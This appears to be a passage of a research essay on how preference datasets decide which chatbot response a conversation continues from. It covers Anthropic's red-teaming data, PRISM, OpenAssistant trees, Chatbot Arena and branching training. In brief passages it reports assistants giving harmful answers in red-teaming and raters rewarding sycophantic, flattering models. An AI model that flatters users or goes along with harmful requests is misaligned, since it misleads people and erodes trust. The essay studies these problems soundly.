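Suppose that, once the assistant has gone along with a harmful request, 80 percent of its next responses are also harmful. Both responses in a pair are then harmful 64 percent of the time, and the preference model is trained to favour the less harmful one. In another 32 percent of pairs, exactly one response is harmful, but the other may be only a curt refusal. If one response in 100 is a skilled attempt at negotiation, only about 2 percent of pairs contain one.

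Even then, a rater looking for the more harmful response could pick the negotiator's long discussion of the harmful plan over a one-line refusal because it contains more about the plan, and so label the discussion as the worse response. A rater who sees little difference between the two may express only the weakest preference, and Anthropic left such comparisons out of the training data. Both effects would make good responses to failure states scarcer in that data than in the sampling model's output.

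*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's data, confirms that the preferred response was sometimes bad. The auditors judged whether each preferred response was harmful in itself, rather than just less harmful than the alternative. Some answered the red-teaming request outright or expressed harmful opinions about minority groups, and were preferred only because the alternative was worse. Others were harmless only because the model failed to produce anything useful.

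The data may still have taught models a crude form of recovery. Ganguli and colleagues reproduce two attacks on models that relied on a preference model trained with red-teaming data. In one, the assistant answers a harmful question, then starts to object as the conversation gets worse. In the other, it stays helpful for a while, making up information, before it refuses. Two examples are too few to establish how often this happened, but they show that a model can learn to stop after a bad start, which is easier than repairing the damage or changing the user's mind.

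### What later projects changed

For Constitutional AI, Anthropic reused its red-teaming conversations but generated new responses to them. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues started with 42,496 human-written prompts and added 140,335 written by a model. An assistant trained only for helpfulness responded to each prompt, criticised its response against a written principle, and rewrote it, repeating the last two steps four times. The researchers then trained a new model on the rewritten responses. In a second stage, a language model compared pairs of responses using 16 such principles, and its judgements replaced human labels for harmlessness.

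Bai, Kadavath and colleagues found the resulting model "virtually never evasive". This is the best evidence that the earlier data lacked good responses more than it lacked failure states, because the model behaved better when many contexts of the same kind came with better responses. It is not a controlled test, because the labels, starting models and most prompts also changed. Some of the old contexts may also not have come from the reversed rule, since they mention red-teaming conversations with a single response per turn, although Ganguli and colleagues describe two.

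The Constitutional AI project also changed the instructions to raters, but only for the tests that compared finished models. When two responses were similarly harmless, raters were to prefer the thoughtful one over the evasive one. The human preference data for training still came from the earlier period. If the test conversations continued from the preferred response, as in Anthropic's usual interface, these 8,135 harmlessness comparisons were a small example of the rule Bai and colleagues had recommended.

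The new instructions seem to have made a considerable difference. The gap in measured harmlessness between the model trained only for helpfulness and the one trained for both goals was much smaller than in the earlier work. The harmlessness rating of the model trained for both also fell late in training, and Bai, Kadavath and colleagues suspect this was because it became more evasive. However, they had also switched to raters from a different company, so the instructions may not account for the whole change.

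For *Aurora-M* (2024), a multilingual model, other developers kept only the first human request from each red-teaming conversation, because they considered several rounds of dialogue unsuitable for their training. They paired these requests with safe responses, which gave them about 5,000 examples and no failure states.

The *BeaverTails* (2023) dataset draws on more than 28,000 red-teaming prompts, some of them from Anthropic. Annotators first checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers to the same question separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. The harm labels show when every answer is unsafe, and the separate rankings allow a refusal to come first for harmlessness and last for helpfulness. This addresses two weaknesses of Anthropic's labels, but *BeaverTails* consists of single questions and answers, so it has no dialogues to continue with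 either the better or the worse response.

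## What is never learned about the rejected response

A rater chooses between two responses before anyone has replied to either, and only the chosen one gets a reply. The data therefore can't show whether the rejected response would have led to a better conversation.

Let V(x, y) be the average quality of the conversation that follows response y in context x. A developer building a chatbot for long conversations would want to know whether V is higher for the chosen response C or the rejected response R. The loop produces a label from a side-by-side comparison of C and R, one example of what follows C, and no example of what follows R. Even the example for C isn't used to evaluate C, because the later records only compare later responses with each other.

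Other conversations can fill part of the gap. If another rater with a similar question picks a response like R, the data include the rest of that conversation. This only works for kinds of response that sometimes win. Suppose 5 percent of the sampling model's first responses are clarifying questions, which win a fifth of their comparisons. By the selection formula, 2 percent of conversations would continue from a clarifying question. That would be about 600 of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 helpfulness conversations, which is enough to study. But raters would have preferred these questions, probably because the request was plainly ambiguous, so they would be a poor guide to how conversations would have gone after the questions that lost.

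Raters can look ahead to some extent. Someone who knows what they want can often tell that a question from the chatbot will save time. Immediate judgements are also practical, because a rater can compare two responses in a minute. The outcome of a conversation is a noisy measure of any single response, since it also depends on the other responses and on the user. To distinguish a response that leads to success 80 percent of the time from one with a 70 percent success rate, a researcher would need to follow about 290 conversations from each (at the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power).

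### A question that loses to a guess

Suppose a user asks how long she can stay in Japan without a visa. One response tells her 90 days, and the other asks which passport she holds. The first is based on a guess that she means the rule for visa-exempt visitors, which is right for many passports but wrong for hers. She doesn't know this, so she picks the response that answers her question.

Suppose a traveler prefers a response that guesses she needs no visa to one that asks which passport she holds. She then asks for a three-week itinerary, and the remaining comparisons are between itineraries. She discovers the mistake at the airport, long after data collection has ended. If she had picked the question, she would have named her passport, learned that she needs a visa, and then asked for the itinerary, with only one short exchange added. The preference model learns only that the guess was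 preferred to the question in this context.

Asking is not always better, though. Suppose the guess is wrong for a share m of the people who ask, and a share s of those people notice and correct it. A right answer is worth 1, minus a cost c if it takes an extra exchange, and a wrong answer that nobody notices is worth nothing. If the clarifying question always leads to the right answer, then

value of guessing = (1 − m) + m · s · (1 − c)

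value of asking = 1 − c

Asking a clarifying question is better than guessing when c is below m(1 − s) / (1 − ms), where m is the share of people for whom the guess is wrong, s is the share of those people who notice, and c is the fraction of a right answer's value lost to the extra exchange. If the guess is wrong for 30 percent of people and none of them notice, asking is better as long as that loss is below 30 percent. The limit falls to 18 percent if half of them notice, and to 4 percent if nine in ten do. So a rater who prefers the guess is not necessarily short-sighted, because a wrong guess that is easy to spot works much like a clarifying question, except that most people already have their answer.

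The loop leaves most of these quantities unmeasured. Conversations that continue from the guess show how often users correct it, but not how often it is wrong without anyone noticing, or how often the question would have led to the right answer. The preference also depends on who rates the comparison. In the example, the guess is right for seven people in ten, so with one rater per comparison it could win most of the time even if every rater knew the visa rules.

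### Labels from simulated replies

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that chatbots rarely ask clarifying questions because annotators judge responses only on the conversation so far. They proposed that annotators answer each clarifying question and read the model's next response before giving their preference. In one example, a user asks about "football", and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini both answer as if the word had only one meaning.

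They tested the idea with simulated users. Their questions came from real Google searches, and human annotators had supplied the answers. Ambiguous questions had several correct answers, and each answer stood for one user who expected it. The procedure for labelling a question was:

1. A model writes six clarifying questions.
2. A second model, which sees the answer a user expects, replies to each clarifying question on that user's behalf.
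3. A third model reads the reply and answers the original question.
4. Each clarifying question is scored by the share of simulated users who get the answer they expected.

Zhang and colleagues paired these clarifying questions and trained on the preferences with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model towards preferred responses without a separate preference model. For comparison, they labelled the same candidates with Starling, a preference model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single responses. The test set had 1,960 questions, about 60 percent of them ambiguous. The table shows the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a system's answers that are correct with the share of expected answers it finds.

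| System | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) | Gemma (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, after imitating questions by GPT-4 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, with Starling's labels added | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, with labels from simulated replies added | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Labels from simulated replies beat Starling's by 4.4 to 5.6 points, and Starling's labels clearly helped only Llama 2. A preference model that scores single responses therefore seems poor at distinguishing useful clarifying questions from useless ones.

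Every candidate in this comparison was a clarifying question, so Starling never ranked a question against a guess, and the result does not establish that raters prefer guesses to questions. The labels also differed in more than their timing. The simulated procedure had access to the correct answers and Starling did not, which may explain some of the gain.

For Llama 2, the scores also rose on questions with only one correct answer, from 31.0 with Starling's labels to 38.3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find correct answers even when the question is unambiguous. Another possibility is that the simulated user, which had access to the expected answer, gave hints. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow the options without stating it.

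In a further experiment, the model could either ask or answer, and ties went to the direct answer. Training on simulated outcomes raised the share of questions on which Llama 2 asked for clarification from 12 to 56 percent, and its F1 score from 21.3 to 24.3. But its decisions to ask or answer matched human judgements of ambiguity only 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for random decisions at the same rate of asking, so the model learned to ask more often but hardly learned to recognise what people consider ambiguous. Matching those judgements wasn't quite the goal, however, since a question is only useful if the model can use the reply.

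*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* reports that human raters gave higher scores to opening responses that ended with a question mark, which complicates the idea that raters dislike questions. The paper's example, "Would you like to know more?", is an offer that can follow an answer, so people may welcome that kind of question and still dislike one asked in place of an answer. Question marks, length, formatting and refusals together explained only about 6 percent of the variation in scores.

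Simulated users are a doubtful substitute for real ones when a conversation has no single correct outcome. For *PRISM-X*, the 2026 follow-up to PRISM, researchers had GPT-4o play each of 530 participants from their profiles. When GPT-4o held its own conversations with four models, its favourite matched the real person's 32 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. The match rate was 40 percent when GPT-4o read the person's actual conversations. Participants' own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on the favourite 69 percent of the time. The simulated users were also more agreeable than the real ones, and their writing was more polished.

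Zhang and colleagues' experiment is less prone to this problem, because a known answer determined the label and the simulated user only had to supply a missing detail. The results don't show that a simulated reply could determine which of two pieces of advice would have led to a better conversation. Conversation trees and side-by-side conversations, in which real people follow more than one branch, provide more direct evidence.

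### When the first rating decides the model

PRISM continued each conversation only with the model whose opening response the participant rated highest on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and broke ties at random. Participants had to continue for at least one more turn. The researchers used 21 models for 8,011 conversations, which averaged 3.4 turns.

Participants rated about 30,000 opening responses, according to the counts in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. About 22,000 of these came from models that the participant rated once and never saw again in that conversation. The other 38,000 or so ratings, 56 percent of the total, come from later turns, where both responses were from the same model. These ratings can show which of that model's responses a participant preferred, but not whether another model would have done better at that point.

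Because of the lock-in, a model's later ratings all come from people who liked its opening response at least as much as the others they saw. Among participants in the United States, even the model most likely to come first did so only 45 percent of the time. Suppose a blunt model wins 10 percent of its openings and averages 80 points in later turns, while a more popular one averages 75. The blunt model may be better at long conversations, or its later ratings may come only from people who enjoy bluntness. A model that starts badly but handles follow-up questions well would receive few ratings for those later answers.

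In return, each participant had a coherent conversation with one model. That model never had to defend or build on another model's responses, and the participant's written feedback on the whole conversation was about that model alone. Using a chatbot at home is much the same, since the model doesn't usually change between turns.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* reports that average scores rose after the first turn and that the gap between the best and worst response narrowed, which it attributes to a "funnel towards a preferred model". The rankings of the 21 models use only opening turns, so the lock-in does not distort them, but they measure first impressions. The topic analysis also uses only opening messages, because no model response had influenced them. The limitations section of the main text covers privacy, the sample and statistical power, but does not mention the lock-in.

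PRISM is evidence about older systems. The researchers collected the data in late 2023, using models such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, and asked them to keep their responses to about 50 words. This limit left little room to recover from a poor opening or to combine an answer with a question.

### Single turns against whole conversations

In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), Smith, Hsu and colleagues compared two ways to find out which of two chatbots people prefer. In the turn-by-turn method, a crowdworker chatted for six turns and, at every turn, chose between one response from each model. The chosen response became part of both models' context. In the other method, crowdworkers read two finished conversations, each between a person and one of the models, and chose the speaker they would rather talk to for a long conversation.

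Every comparison included BlenderBot 3B, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. It was compared with a version not trained on dialogue, a version with no minimum response length, and a version with 90 million parameters. The table shows how often BlenderBot 3B won on the question about overall preference.

| Rival | Won more turns than its rival (turns 2–6) | Share of turns won (turns 2–6) | Whole conversations won |
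|---|---|---|---|
| No training on dialogue | 93% | 82% | 70% |
| No minimum length | 74% | 67% | 77% |
| 90 million parameters | 49% | 52% | 56% |

Smith and colleagues compare the 93 and 74 percent in the first column of results with the whole-conversation results, but these figures overstate the difference between the models on a typical turn. A conversation counts as a win if BlenderBot 3B won more of its turns, which pushes any advantage towards 100 percent. A model that wins each turn with probability 0.82, independently of the others, wins at least three of five turns 96 percent of the time, and one with probability 0.67 does so 80 percent of the time. Measured by share of turns won, the turn-by-turn method still favours BlenderBot 3B more strongly than the whole-conversation method does in the dialogue comparison, but by 12 points instead of 23. In the length comparison, it favours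 BlenderBot 3B less strongly, by 10 points instead of 3.

The samples were also small. A turn-by-turn comparison had an average of 231 ratings from about 38 conversations, so the 74 percent has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way. The difference between 74 and 77 percent could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between 93 and 70 percent is too large for that.

The shared context is one possible reason the methods disagree. In the dialogue comparison, BlenderBot 3B won about four turns in five, so by the sixth turn it had typically written four of the five earlier responses. Its rival was mostly continuing a conversation that another model had written. This could help a weak model by giving it less chance to repeat or contradict itself, or hurt it by making it continue in an unfamiliar style. The gap between the models would be smaller than in whole conversations if the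 shared context helped the weaker one, as in the length comparison, and larger if it hurt, as in the dialogue comparison.

Smith and colleagues suggest other explanations: a response that makes little sense is more obvious during a conversation than when reading the finished text, while differences in length stand out most when two whole conversations appear side by side. The study did not separate these explanations from the effect of shared context, because the two methods differed in both context and the judge's role. A test of shared context alone would have the same people chat with both models and choose at every turn, with each model continuing its own conversation in one condition and a shared one in the other.

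Smith and colleagues expected BlenderBot 3B to be better and counted a method as more sensitive if it favoured that model more strongly, but a higher win rate does not make a method more accurate. Judgements of whole conversations also have biases. When crowdworkers rated a single chatbot, their final score was more closely related to their ratings of later turns than of earlier ones, which suggests that they gave more weight to what they had just read.

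An opening turn can be misleading. In the study by Smith and colleagues, every conversation began with the crowdworker typing "Hi!", and BlenderBot 3B did very badly against the 90-million-parameter version on its first response. They suggest that this was because the larger model began with "Hi" or "Hello" less often. Under PRISM's rule, many of these conversations would have continued with the smaller model because of its greeting. PRISM's participants mostly opened with real questions, so they had more information for their first ratings.

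All the models in Smith and colleagues' study are tiny by current standards, and the untuned one often lost the thread of a conversation. *PRISM-X* provides a newer comparison, from September 2025. Its 530 returning participants saw opening responses from four models and picked a favourite, but this time they went on to chat with all four side by side, not just their favourite. They chatted for at least two minutes, about five turns, and then ranked the models. One was an unmodified Llama model, and another was Llama with a description of the participant in its instructions. The other two were versions of Llama trained on PRISM's preferences, one on everyone's together and one tailored to each participant.

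The models ranked in the same order before and after the conversations. On the opening response, the tailored version's odds of being the favourite were 1.46 times the unmodified model's, and the odds for the version trained on everyone's preferences were 1.31 times. After the conversations, these figures rose to 1.70 and 1.60. The model with the description stayed at 0.80. People's first impressions therefore favoured the models they liked better overall, but understated the advantage of the two trained ones.

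This is somewhat reassuring about PRISM's opening-turn rankings, but less so about locking in a model for a particular person, because the group's order can stay the same while many individuals change their minds in opposite directions. Even after full conversations, participants rated one model highest but ranked another first in 31 percent of trials, so one rating of one response is a weak basis for dropping three models. The four models were also all based on Llama, so their quality over several turns was less likely to differ than that of models from different developers. Participants had already picked a favourite before the longer conversation, which may have influenced their final ranking.

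Even after full conversations in *PRISM-X*, participants still gave higher ratings to models that flattered them or agreed too readily. Each extra point on a ten-point sycophancy scale was associated with a rating about 2.3 points higher out of 100, with response length and three other traits held constant. People who rate a model after a longer conversation can account for a wrong guess that becomes clear two turns later, but not for harm that appears only after the conversation ends.

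## Conversation trees and other rules for continuing

We can learn what follows a rejected response only if someone continues the conversation from it. Nobody did this in Anthropic's helpfulness data, and PRISM continued only with the model whose first response the participant rated highest. A *conversation tree* is a set of conversations that share a first message and split wherever a message has several replies, so more than one response can be continued. Rules that take less work follow a single branch that the rater doesn't choose, for instance one picked at random.

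### How OpenAssistant grew its trees

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to build an open chatbot. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the 161,443 messages, in 35 languages, that more than 13,500 people contributed. A conversation tree starts with an opening message from a volunteer playing the user. Other volunteers write replies as the assistant, others answer those replies as the user, and so on. Any path from the opening message to a later one reads as an ordinary conversation.

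The website gave volunteers single tasks, such as writing one reply, checking one message or ranking the replies to one message, so nobody had to follow a conversation from start to finish. In live collection, branching would require the same person to write follow-ups to both responses, and single tasks avoid this. But the person who follows up on a bad reply is then usually not the person who needed help. The guidelines asked volunteers for sensible follow-up questions, so the data may understate how often real users object or give up.

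A complete tree went through these stages:

1. **Selection.** Three reviewers checked the opening message, and a lottery picked which opening messages could grow, because volunteers wrote far more of them than the project could use.
2. **Growth.** Volunteers added replies, and others checked each reply for spam, rule-breaking and quality.
3. **Ranking.** At least three volunteers ranked the assistant replies to the same message. They could also mark all of them as factually incorrect, which a ranking alone can't express.
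4. **Export.** The project merged the rankings and released the tree.

OpenAssistant merged conflicting rankings using *ranked pairs*, a voting method that accepts the strongest majorities first and skips any that would contradict those already accepted.

Of the 66,497 trees in the first release, 52,159 consisted of an opening message still waiting in the lottery, and 10,968 were complete. The complete trees held 92,365 messages, or only about 8.4 each. The settings changed during collection, but those that Kilcher and colleagues list allow two replies to a user's message and one follow-up to each assistant reply, with a target of nine messages per tree. A tree with every branch filled reaches nine messages after only two assistant turns (one opening message, two replies, two follow-ups and four more replies). Some trees were deeper and narrower, but few were deep enough for one error to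 lead to several others.

### Whether rank decided which replies grew

When the platform chose a message to extend, it favoured those with fewer than two replies. A related setting of 0.75 is presumably the probability that it applied this preference. None of the listed settings makes the choice depend on a reply's rank.

It is less clear whether volunteers extended replies before ranking them. Kilcher and colleagues list ranking among the tasks of the growth stage in their main text, but their appendix mentions a backlog of trees waiting to enter a separate ranking stage. *Get Message Tree State*, a documentation page from LAION, the non-profit that hosted the project's website, lists "ranking" directly after "growing". In a later release, OpenAssistant also counted the two stages separately, with 3,102 trees still growing and 20 in ranking. Most trees therefore probably finished growing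 before anyone ranked their replies, in which case rank could not have influenced which replies received a follow-up.

Kilcher and colleagues don't report whether low-ranked replies have follow-ups as often as high-ranked ones. Anyone could check this, since OpenAssistant released whole conversation trees with the replies' ranks. A small difference would not be surprising, because volunteers could skip tasks and may have avoided replies that were dull or hard to answer.

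If there is no such difference, the contexts differ sharply from Anthropic's. In a full nine-message tree, one of the two second-turn comparisons follows the preferred reply and the other follows the rejected one, so the usual loop would have dropped half of the second-turn contexts.

### How selection returns

Review removed some bad replies before they could serve as contexts. The listed settings required three reviews per reply and an acceptance score of at least 0.6. Volunteers could get a message deleted by flagging it as spam, and moderators examined messages labelled as hateful, sexual or otherwise inappropriate. Deleting a message also deleted everything below it, so a good answer to an abusive message would be lost too.

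In a sample of 74,781 messages from both roles in five languages, reviewers or moderators had deleted 3,422 (4.6 percent). An automatic toxicity detector gave the deleted messages an average obscenity score of 1.97 percent, compared with 0.57 percent for the rest. Both averages are low, and Kilcher and colleagues suggest that moderators also deleted messages for factual errors or poor grammar. Review therefore probably removed some ordinary mistakes as well as abuse, but factual errors that every reviewer missed would have stayed.

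The remaining failures are mostly human ones because people wrote nearly all the replies. Only 8,576 messages in the whole dataset were synthetic. A volunteer may misremember a date or write too little, but is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model, such as giving a fluent answer with an invented source. These trees therefore give developers only partial evidence of how a chatbot should continue after its own errors.

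Kilcher and colleagues trained their preference models on rankings of human replies, whereas earlier work at OpenAI had used rankings of a model's own responses. Reinforcement learning with these preference models did not bring the uniform gains OpenAI had reported, and the team suspects the difference in data is part of the reason.

Training on only some of a tree's branches can also undo its benefit. Kilcher and colleagues trained one of their chatbots on only the top-ranked conversation paths, leaving out the other branches the project had collected. If each message has two replies and the rankings are reliable, this leaves the same contexts as a loop that continues from the preferred response.

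Dropping the lower-ranked branches made practical sense because the chatbots learned by imitating every assistant reply in a conversation, so a path with a bad reply in the middle would have taught them to write that reply too. The preference models did not have this problem, because they learned only from differences between replies to the same message. A recipe for another chatbot kept up to two replies per message, which removes few replies if most messages have no more than two. It also added several other datasets, so it is hard to judge the value of the lower-ranked branches by comparing the two chatbots.

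### Continuing at random in MultiTalk

In *MultiTalk*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) chose at random which responses to extend. They wrote 120 everyday scenarios, each with two characters, such as strangers on the metro who notice they are reading the same book. An annotator wrote ten different things the first character might say. The researchers picked three at random, and for each one an annotator wrote ten possible responses by the other character. They repeated this for up to six turns and collected 320,804 responses.

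Random continuation makes such a tree feasible. If three responses always continue, six turns require

10 + 30 + 90 + 270 + 810 + 2,430 = 3,640 responses per scenario

If all ten continued, the total would be 1,111,110. The actual average was 2,673, so the annotators did not fill in every branch. Even so, each scenario has hundreds of endings that share their early turns.

As with a coin flip, there is no selection for quality. Path dependence remains but is weaker, because three branches continue at each turn rather than one.

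A single annotator wrote all ten responses, however, so they aren't independent samples of what people would say. Someone asked for a tenth response will try to think of something unusual. The random draw preserves the mix of responses that the annotators wrote, which is probably more varied than ordinary talk. The conversations also have no assistant and no user with a task. MultiTalk demonstrates a way to sample a tree, but it has no preferences between responses, so it can't be used directly to train a preference model.

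The dataset contains several continuations of several responses to the same context, which the usual loop lacks. Dou and colleagues used these to train a model that selects words for their effect on the listener. They had a classifier label the emotion of each response, then averaged the emotions of the replies to it. A response whose replies were mostly angry counted as one that provokes anger. A developer could replace emotion with a measure of success to estimate how well conversations go after a given chatbot response.

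Dou and colleagues trained their model only on the last response in each path and treated everything before it as context. An opening remark appears in every path below it, so training on whole paths would have repeated the early turns many times. This method would also solve OpenAssistant's imitation problem, since a model could learn from a good reply that follows a bad one without learning to write the bad one.

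### Trees that models grow and people prune

In *InterMT*, the dataset of conversations with text and images, models mostly determined how each conversation continued. Starting from one of 15,604 seed questions, they wrote answers and then follow-up questions. For each follow-up, they drafted ten candidates and kept one to three after automatic checks for quality and repetition. They then answered each remaining follow-up more than ten times and kept two to four answers, based on relevance and quality. This produced a tree that branched at both user and assistant turns.

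This already selects strongly among answers, so the remaining failures are mostly those that the filter misses or that nearly all the answers share. The contexts therefore depend heavily on which failures the filtering models don't detect.

More selection followed once the trees had grown. Each seed question produced at least eight conversations, about 125,000 in total, and pruning left 52,600. Human annotators then scored individual turns and whole conversations, and these scores determined which branches were kept. The final trees were at least five turns deep.

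A judge who prunes a finished tree knows how each branch turned out, unlike one who chooses a response at every turn. The judge can therefore keep a clarifying question that looked unhelpful at first but led to a good answer, or remove a response that looked fine if the conversation went badly two turns later. *InterMT* reports that models sometimes drifted away from what the user wanted even though their individual responses scored well, a problem that judging single turns would not reveal.

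However, late pruning may not preserve failure states, because an annotator looking for good conversations has little reason to keep one that failed. Among conversations with an early error, the annotator is most likely to keep those in which the assistant recovered. These would be good examples to imitate, but a preference model could not learn what made the recovery better without failed attempts to compare it with.

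### Two conversations side by side

Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, instead continues both branches until the visitor votes. The visitor writes a message, two anonymous models respond, and the visitor's next message goes to both. Each model sees only its own earlier responses. The visitor can vote at any point.

After the first turn, the two models have different contexts, but the user's next message goes to both. In the conversation about the wilting basil, one chatbot asked about watering and the other advised watering twice a day. The user's reply, "every morning, and the pot has no holes", answers the first chatbot's question but is a strange response to the second's advice. The second chatbot's next response may then look worse only because the user's message was unclear in its context.

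The change in context also affects what a vote can teach. Suppose the score of a response has two parts: s(x), for how well the conversation x has gone so far, and a(x, y), for how good response y is in that conversation. In Anthropic's records s(x) cancels, because both candidates share a context. When model A has conversation x and model B has conversation z, it does not:

difference = s(x) − s(z) + a(x, A) − a(z, B)

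Votes on side-by-side conversations therefore contain information about which conversation is going better overall. But a single vote can't separate this from the quality of the latest responses. If the visitor prefers model A after four turns, the cause might be its first response or its last.

No rater removes bad responses from either branch, so with the 10 percent failure rate from the worked example, 34 percent of each model's contexts would contain a failure after four turns if every visitor kept going. Suppose instead that visitors vote and leave as soon as exactly one of the two responses fails, because the winner is then obvious. At each turn, conversations continue only if both responses are sound (81 percent of pairs) or both fail (1 percent). After four turns, 1 − (0.81/0.82)⁴, or 4.8 percent, of the surviving contexts contain a failure, which is close to the 3.9 percent for a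 perfect rater who always continues from the better response. Real visitors are less consistent, but the example shows that letting visitors stop can select contexts nearly as strongly as a continuation rule.

### New answers inside old conversations

The conversations in *HelpSteer3-Preference* come from WildChat and ShareGPT, two collections of real people's chats with ChatGPT. The dataset's developers at NVIDIA did not want any text by ChatGPT in their data, even as context, so they kept the users' messages and had other models fill in the assistant's turns. Annotators saw only the new versions. The dataset has 40,476 comparisons, with an average of 3.5 turns of context.

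The same 17 models, ranging from about two billion to 340 billion parameters, wrote both the earlier responses and the candidates. Nobody picked the better of two responses at each turn, so mistakes by weak models can enter the context about as often as those models make them. The developers filtered out unsafe material and limited the context to 2,000 words.

The weakness is that users wrote their later messages in reply to the original responses, not the new ones. If someone told ChatGPT that its code crashed on line 12, the new response may have no line 12, or its code may work. The new context then contains a complaint about an error that isn't there. A new response can also contain an error that the user doesn't mention because they never saw it. A model trained on such contexts might learn to accept unfounded criticism, or to ignore its own mistakes because the user seems content. How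 often either mismatch occurs is unknown, because annotators judged only the final responses.

Some selection also remains in the users' messages. A conversation with five user messages exists because the person wanted to continue after ChatGPT's first four answers. People who gave up after a bad answer left only short conversations, and replacing the answers does not recover the messages they would otherwise have written.

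At the end, the developers also filtered out any comparison for which even one of the three to five annotators judged neither response valid. This makes sense for label quality, but both responses probably fail more often after the conversation has already gone wrong. The filter may therefore remove failure states that the regenerated context had allowed into the data.

### What full branching costs

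If the conversation continues from both responses, the number of new comparisons doubles at every turn. A conversation of n turns takes 2ⁿ − 1 comparisons in total, instead of the n needed when only one response continues. Five turns take 31 comparisons, and ten take 1,023. If there are four candidates at every turn and all of them continue, five turns take 341. Someone also has to write a user message before each comparison, so the writing increases at the same rate as the labelling.

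The same money could instead pay for six separate five-turn conversations, which take 30 comparisons and cover six opening messages rather than one. The 31 comparisons in a tree overlap heavily because they all concern the same request, and the 16 in the last turn differ only in the earlier turns of the conversation. For a developer who wants a chatbot to handle many subjects, six conversations are usually a better use of the money.

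A partial tree requires far fewer comparisons. The rater could continue from the chosen response as usual but, after one of the first four turns, picked at random, also follow the rejected response to the end. This adds between one and four comparisons, for an average total of 7.5. Each conversation then provides one direct comparison between what followed the chosen response and what followed the rejected one. One such pair is weak evidence, but several hundred could show which kinds of response raters undervalue.

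The single branch can also be picked at random, which requires no extra comparisons. A coin flip between the two candidates brings the share of contexts with a failure back to 34 percent. If that is too much of a burden on live users, the conversation could continue from the preferred response four times out of five and from the rejected one otherwise. With a perfect rater, 17 percent of contexts then contain a failure after four turns. That is the same share as in the earlier example, where the rater is wrong in 20 percent of mixed pairs, but here all the labels are correct.

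Researchers can also correct for a known probability. To estimate what a coin flip would have produced, they count each continuation from a chosen response 0.625 times (0.5/0.8) and each one from a rejected response 2.5 times (0.5/0.2), and multiply these weights across turns. After four turns, the weights range from 0.15 to 39, so a few conversations dominate the result, and 1,000 conversations carry about as much information as 168 from a coin flip. Researchers can't correct for the usual rule, because it never continues the conversation from the rejected response.

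### Whether branching helps training

In *Conversation Forests*, Savage (2025) tested whether a model learns more from branching conversations than from separate ones. Savage trained models to interview patients. The model being trained played the doctor and asked two questions, and another model played a patient with a known illness. OpenAI's GPT-4o then made a diagnosis from the conversation, and a second copy graded the diagnosis as right, partly right or wrong.

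In the branching version, the doctor model asked four different first questions. After the patient answered each one, it asked four different second questions. Each of the 16 conversations received a grade, and a first question's score was the average grade of the four conversations that followed it. Training favoured questions that scored better than their alternatives. In the linear version, the model held ten separate conversations about the same patient.

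Savage matched the amount of text in both versions, so the doctor model wrote 20 questions per patient in each (4 + 16 and 10 × 2). The table shows the share of possible points each model earned on new cases.

| Model | Before training | Linear training | Branching training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 45.1% | 45.4% | 49.2% |
| Ministral (8B) | 45.5% | 36.2% | 48.8% |

Branching scored higher than linear training for both models, by 3.8 and 12.6 points. The second gap is larger mostly because linear training made Ministral much worse. Compared with the untrained models, branching added 4.1 and 3.3 points. Savage also tried two standard ways to improve linear training, a first round of imitation training and a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but neither helped.

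Llama also asked more open questions after branching training than after linear training. Three medical professionals rated the questions in 100 test conversations from 1 (very open) to 5 (very narrow). The average was 2.7 after branching training and 3.1 after linear training (p = 0.04). Savage suggests that branching let the model learn that open questions, such as whether the patient has noticed any other symptoms, lead to more informative answers.

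The suggested mechanism makes sense, because averaging the four outcomes after a first question halves the error from chance if they are independent. But the branching model also received 60 percent more feedback. With the same number of questions, the branching version produced 16 graded diagnoses per patient and the linear version produced ten. The two versions also differed in how they turned grades into training signals. Savage's table has no margins of error, and it is unclear whether the gain would carry over to ordinary chat, because the models were small, the interviews had two questions, and each response was limited to 20 tokens (about 15 words). Savage expects the gain to grow in longer conversations, where full branching would also require much more computation.

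The experiment provides more evidence about path dependence than about selection. In neither version did a rater or a preference model choose which question to continue from, so both kept weak questions as often as the doctor model asked them. The closest match to the usual loop is SWEET-RL, an earlier method that, by Savage's account, scores several responses at each turn and continues from a top-ranked one. He argues that this leaves too little variety in the contexts, but he did not compare it with his own method. A test of the usual loop would need a third group of conversations that continue only from the preferred question.

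### The rules compared

The table below applies the rules to the worked example, with two independent candidates per turn, a failure rate of 10 percent and a perfect rater. The third column gives the share of contexts at the fifth assistant turn that contain at least one failure, before any review or filtering. The fourth column gives the number of judgements needed to take one opening message through five turns.

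| What continues | Who decides | Contexts with a failure | Judgements | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen response | Rater | 3.9% | 5 | Nothing follows the rejected response |
| The more harmful response, as in red-teaming | Rater | 57% | 5 | Nothing follows a promising first attempt |
| Either response, with equal probability | Chance | 34% | 5 | Users must often build on a response they disliked |
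| The rejected response one time in five | Chance | 17% | 5 | Corrections for the rule rely on a few conversations |
| Both responses | Nobody | 34% | 31 | Most of the work goes into a single opening message |
| Both responses, but training uses only the top-ranked path | Developer, afterwards | 3.9% | 31 | The developer pays for branches and then discards them |
| Several responses, with pruning at the end | Models, then annotators | Depends on the pruning | Varies | Conversations that collapsed are the likeliest to go |
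| Two separate conversations | Visitor, by staying or leaving | 34%, or 4.8% if visitors leave at the first clear difference | 1 | Later responses no longer share a context |
| New responses between a real user's old messages | Nobody | 34% | 1, on the last turn | The user's messages may not fit the new responses |

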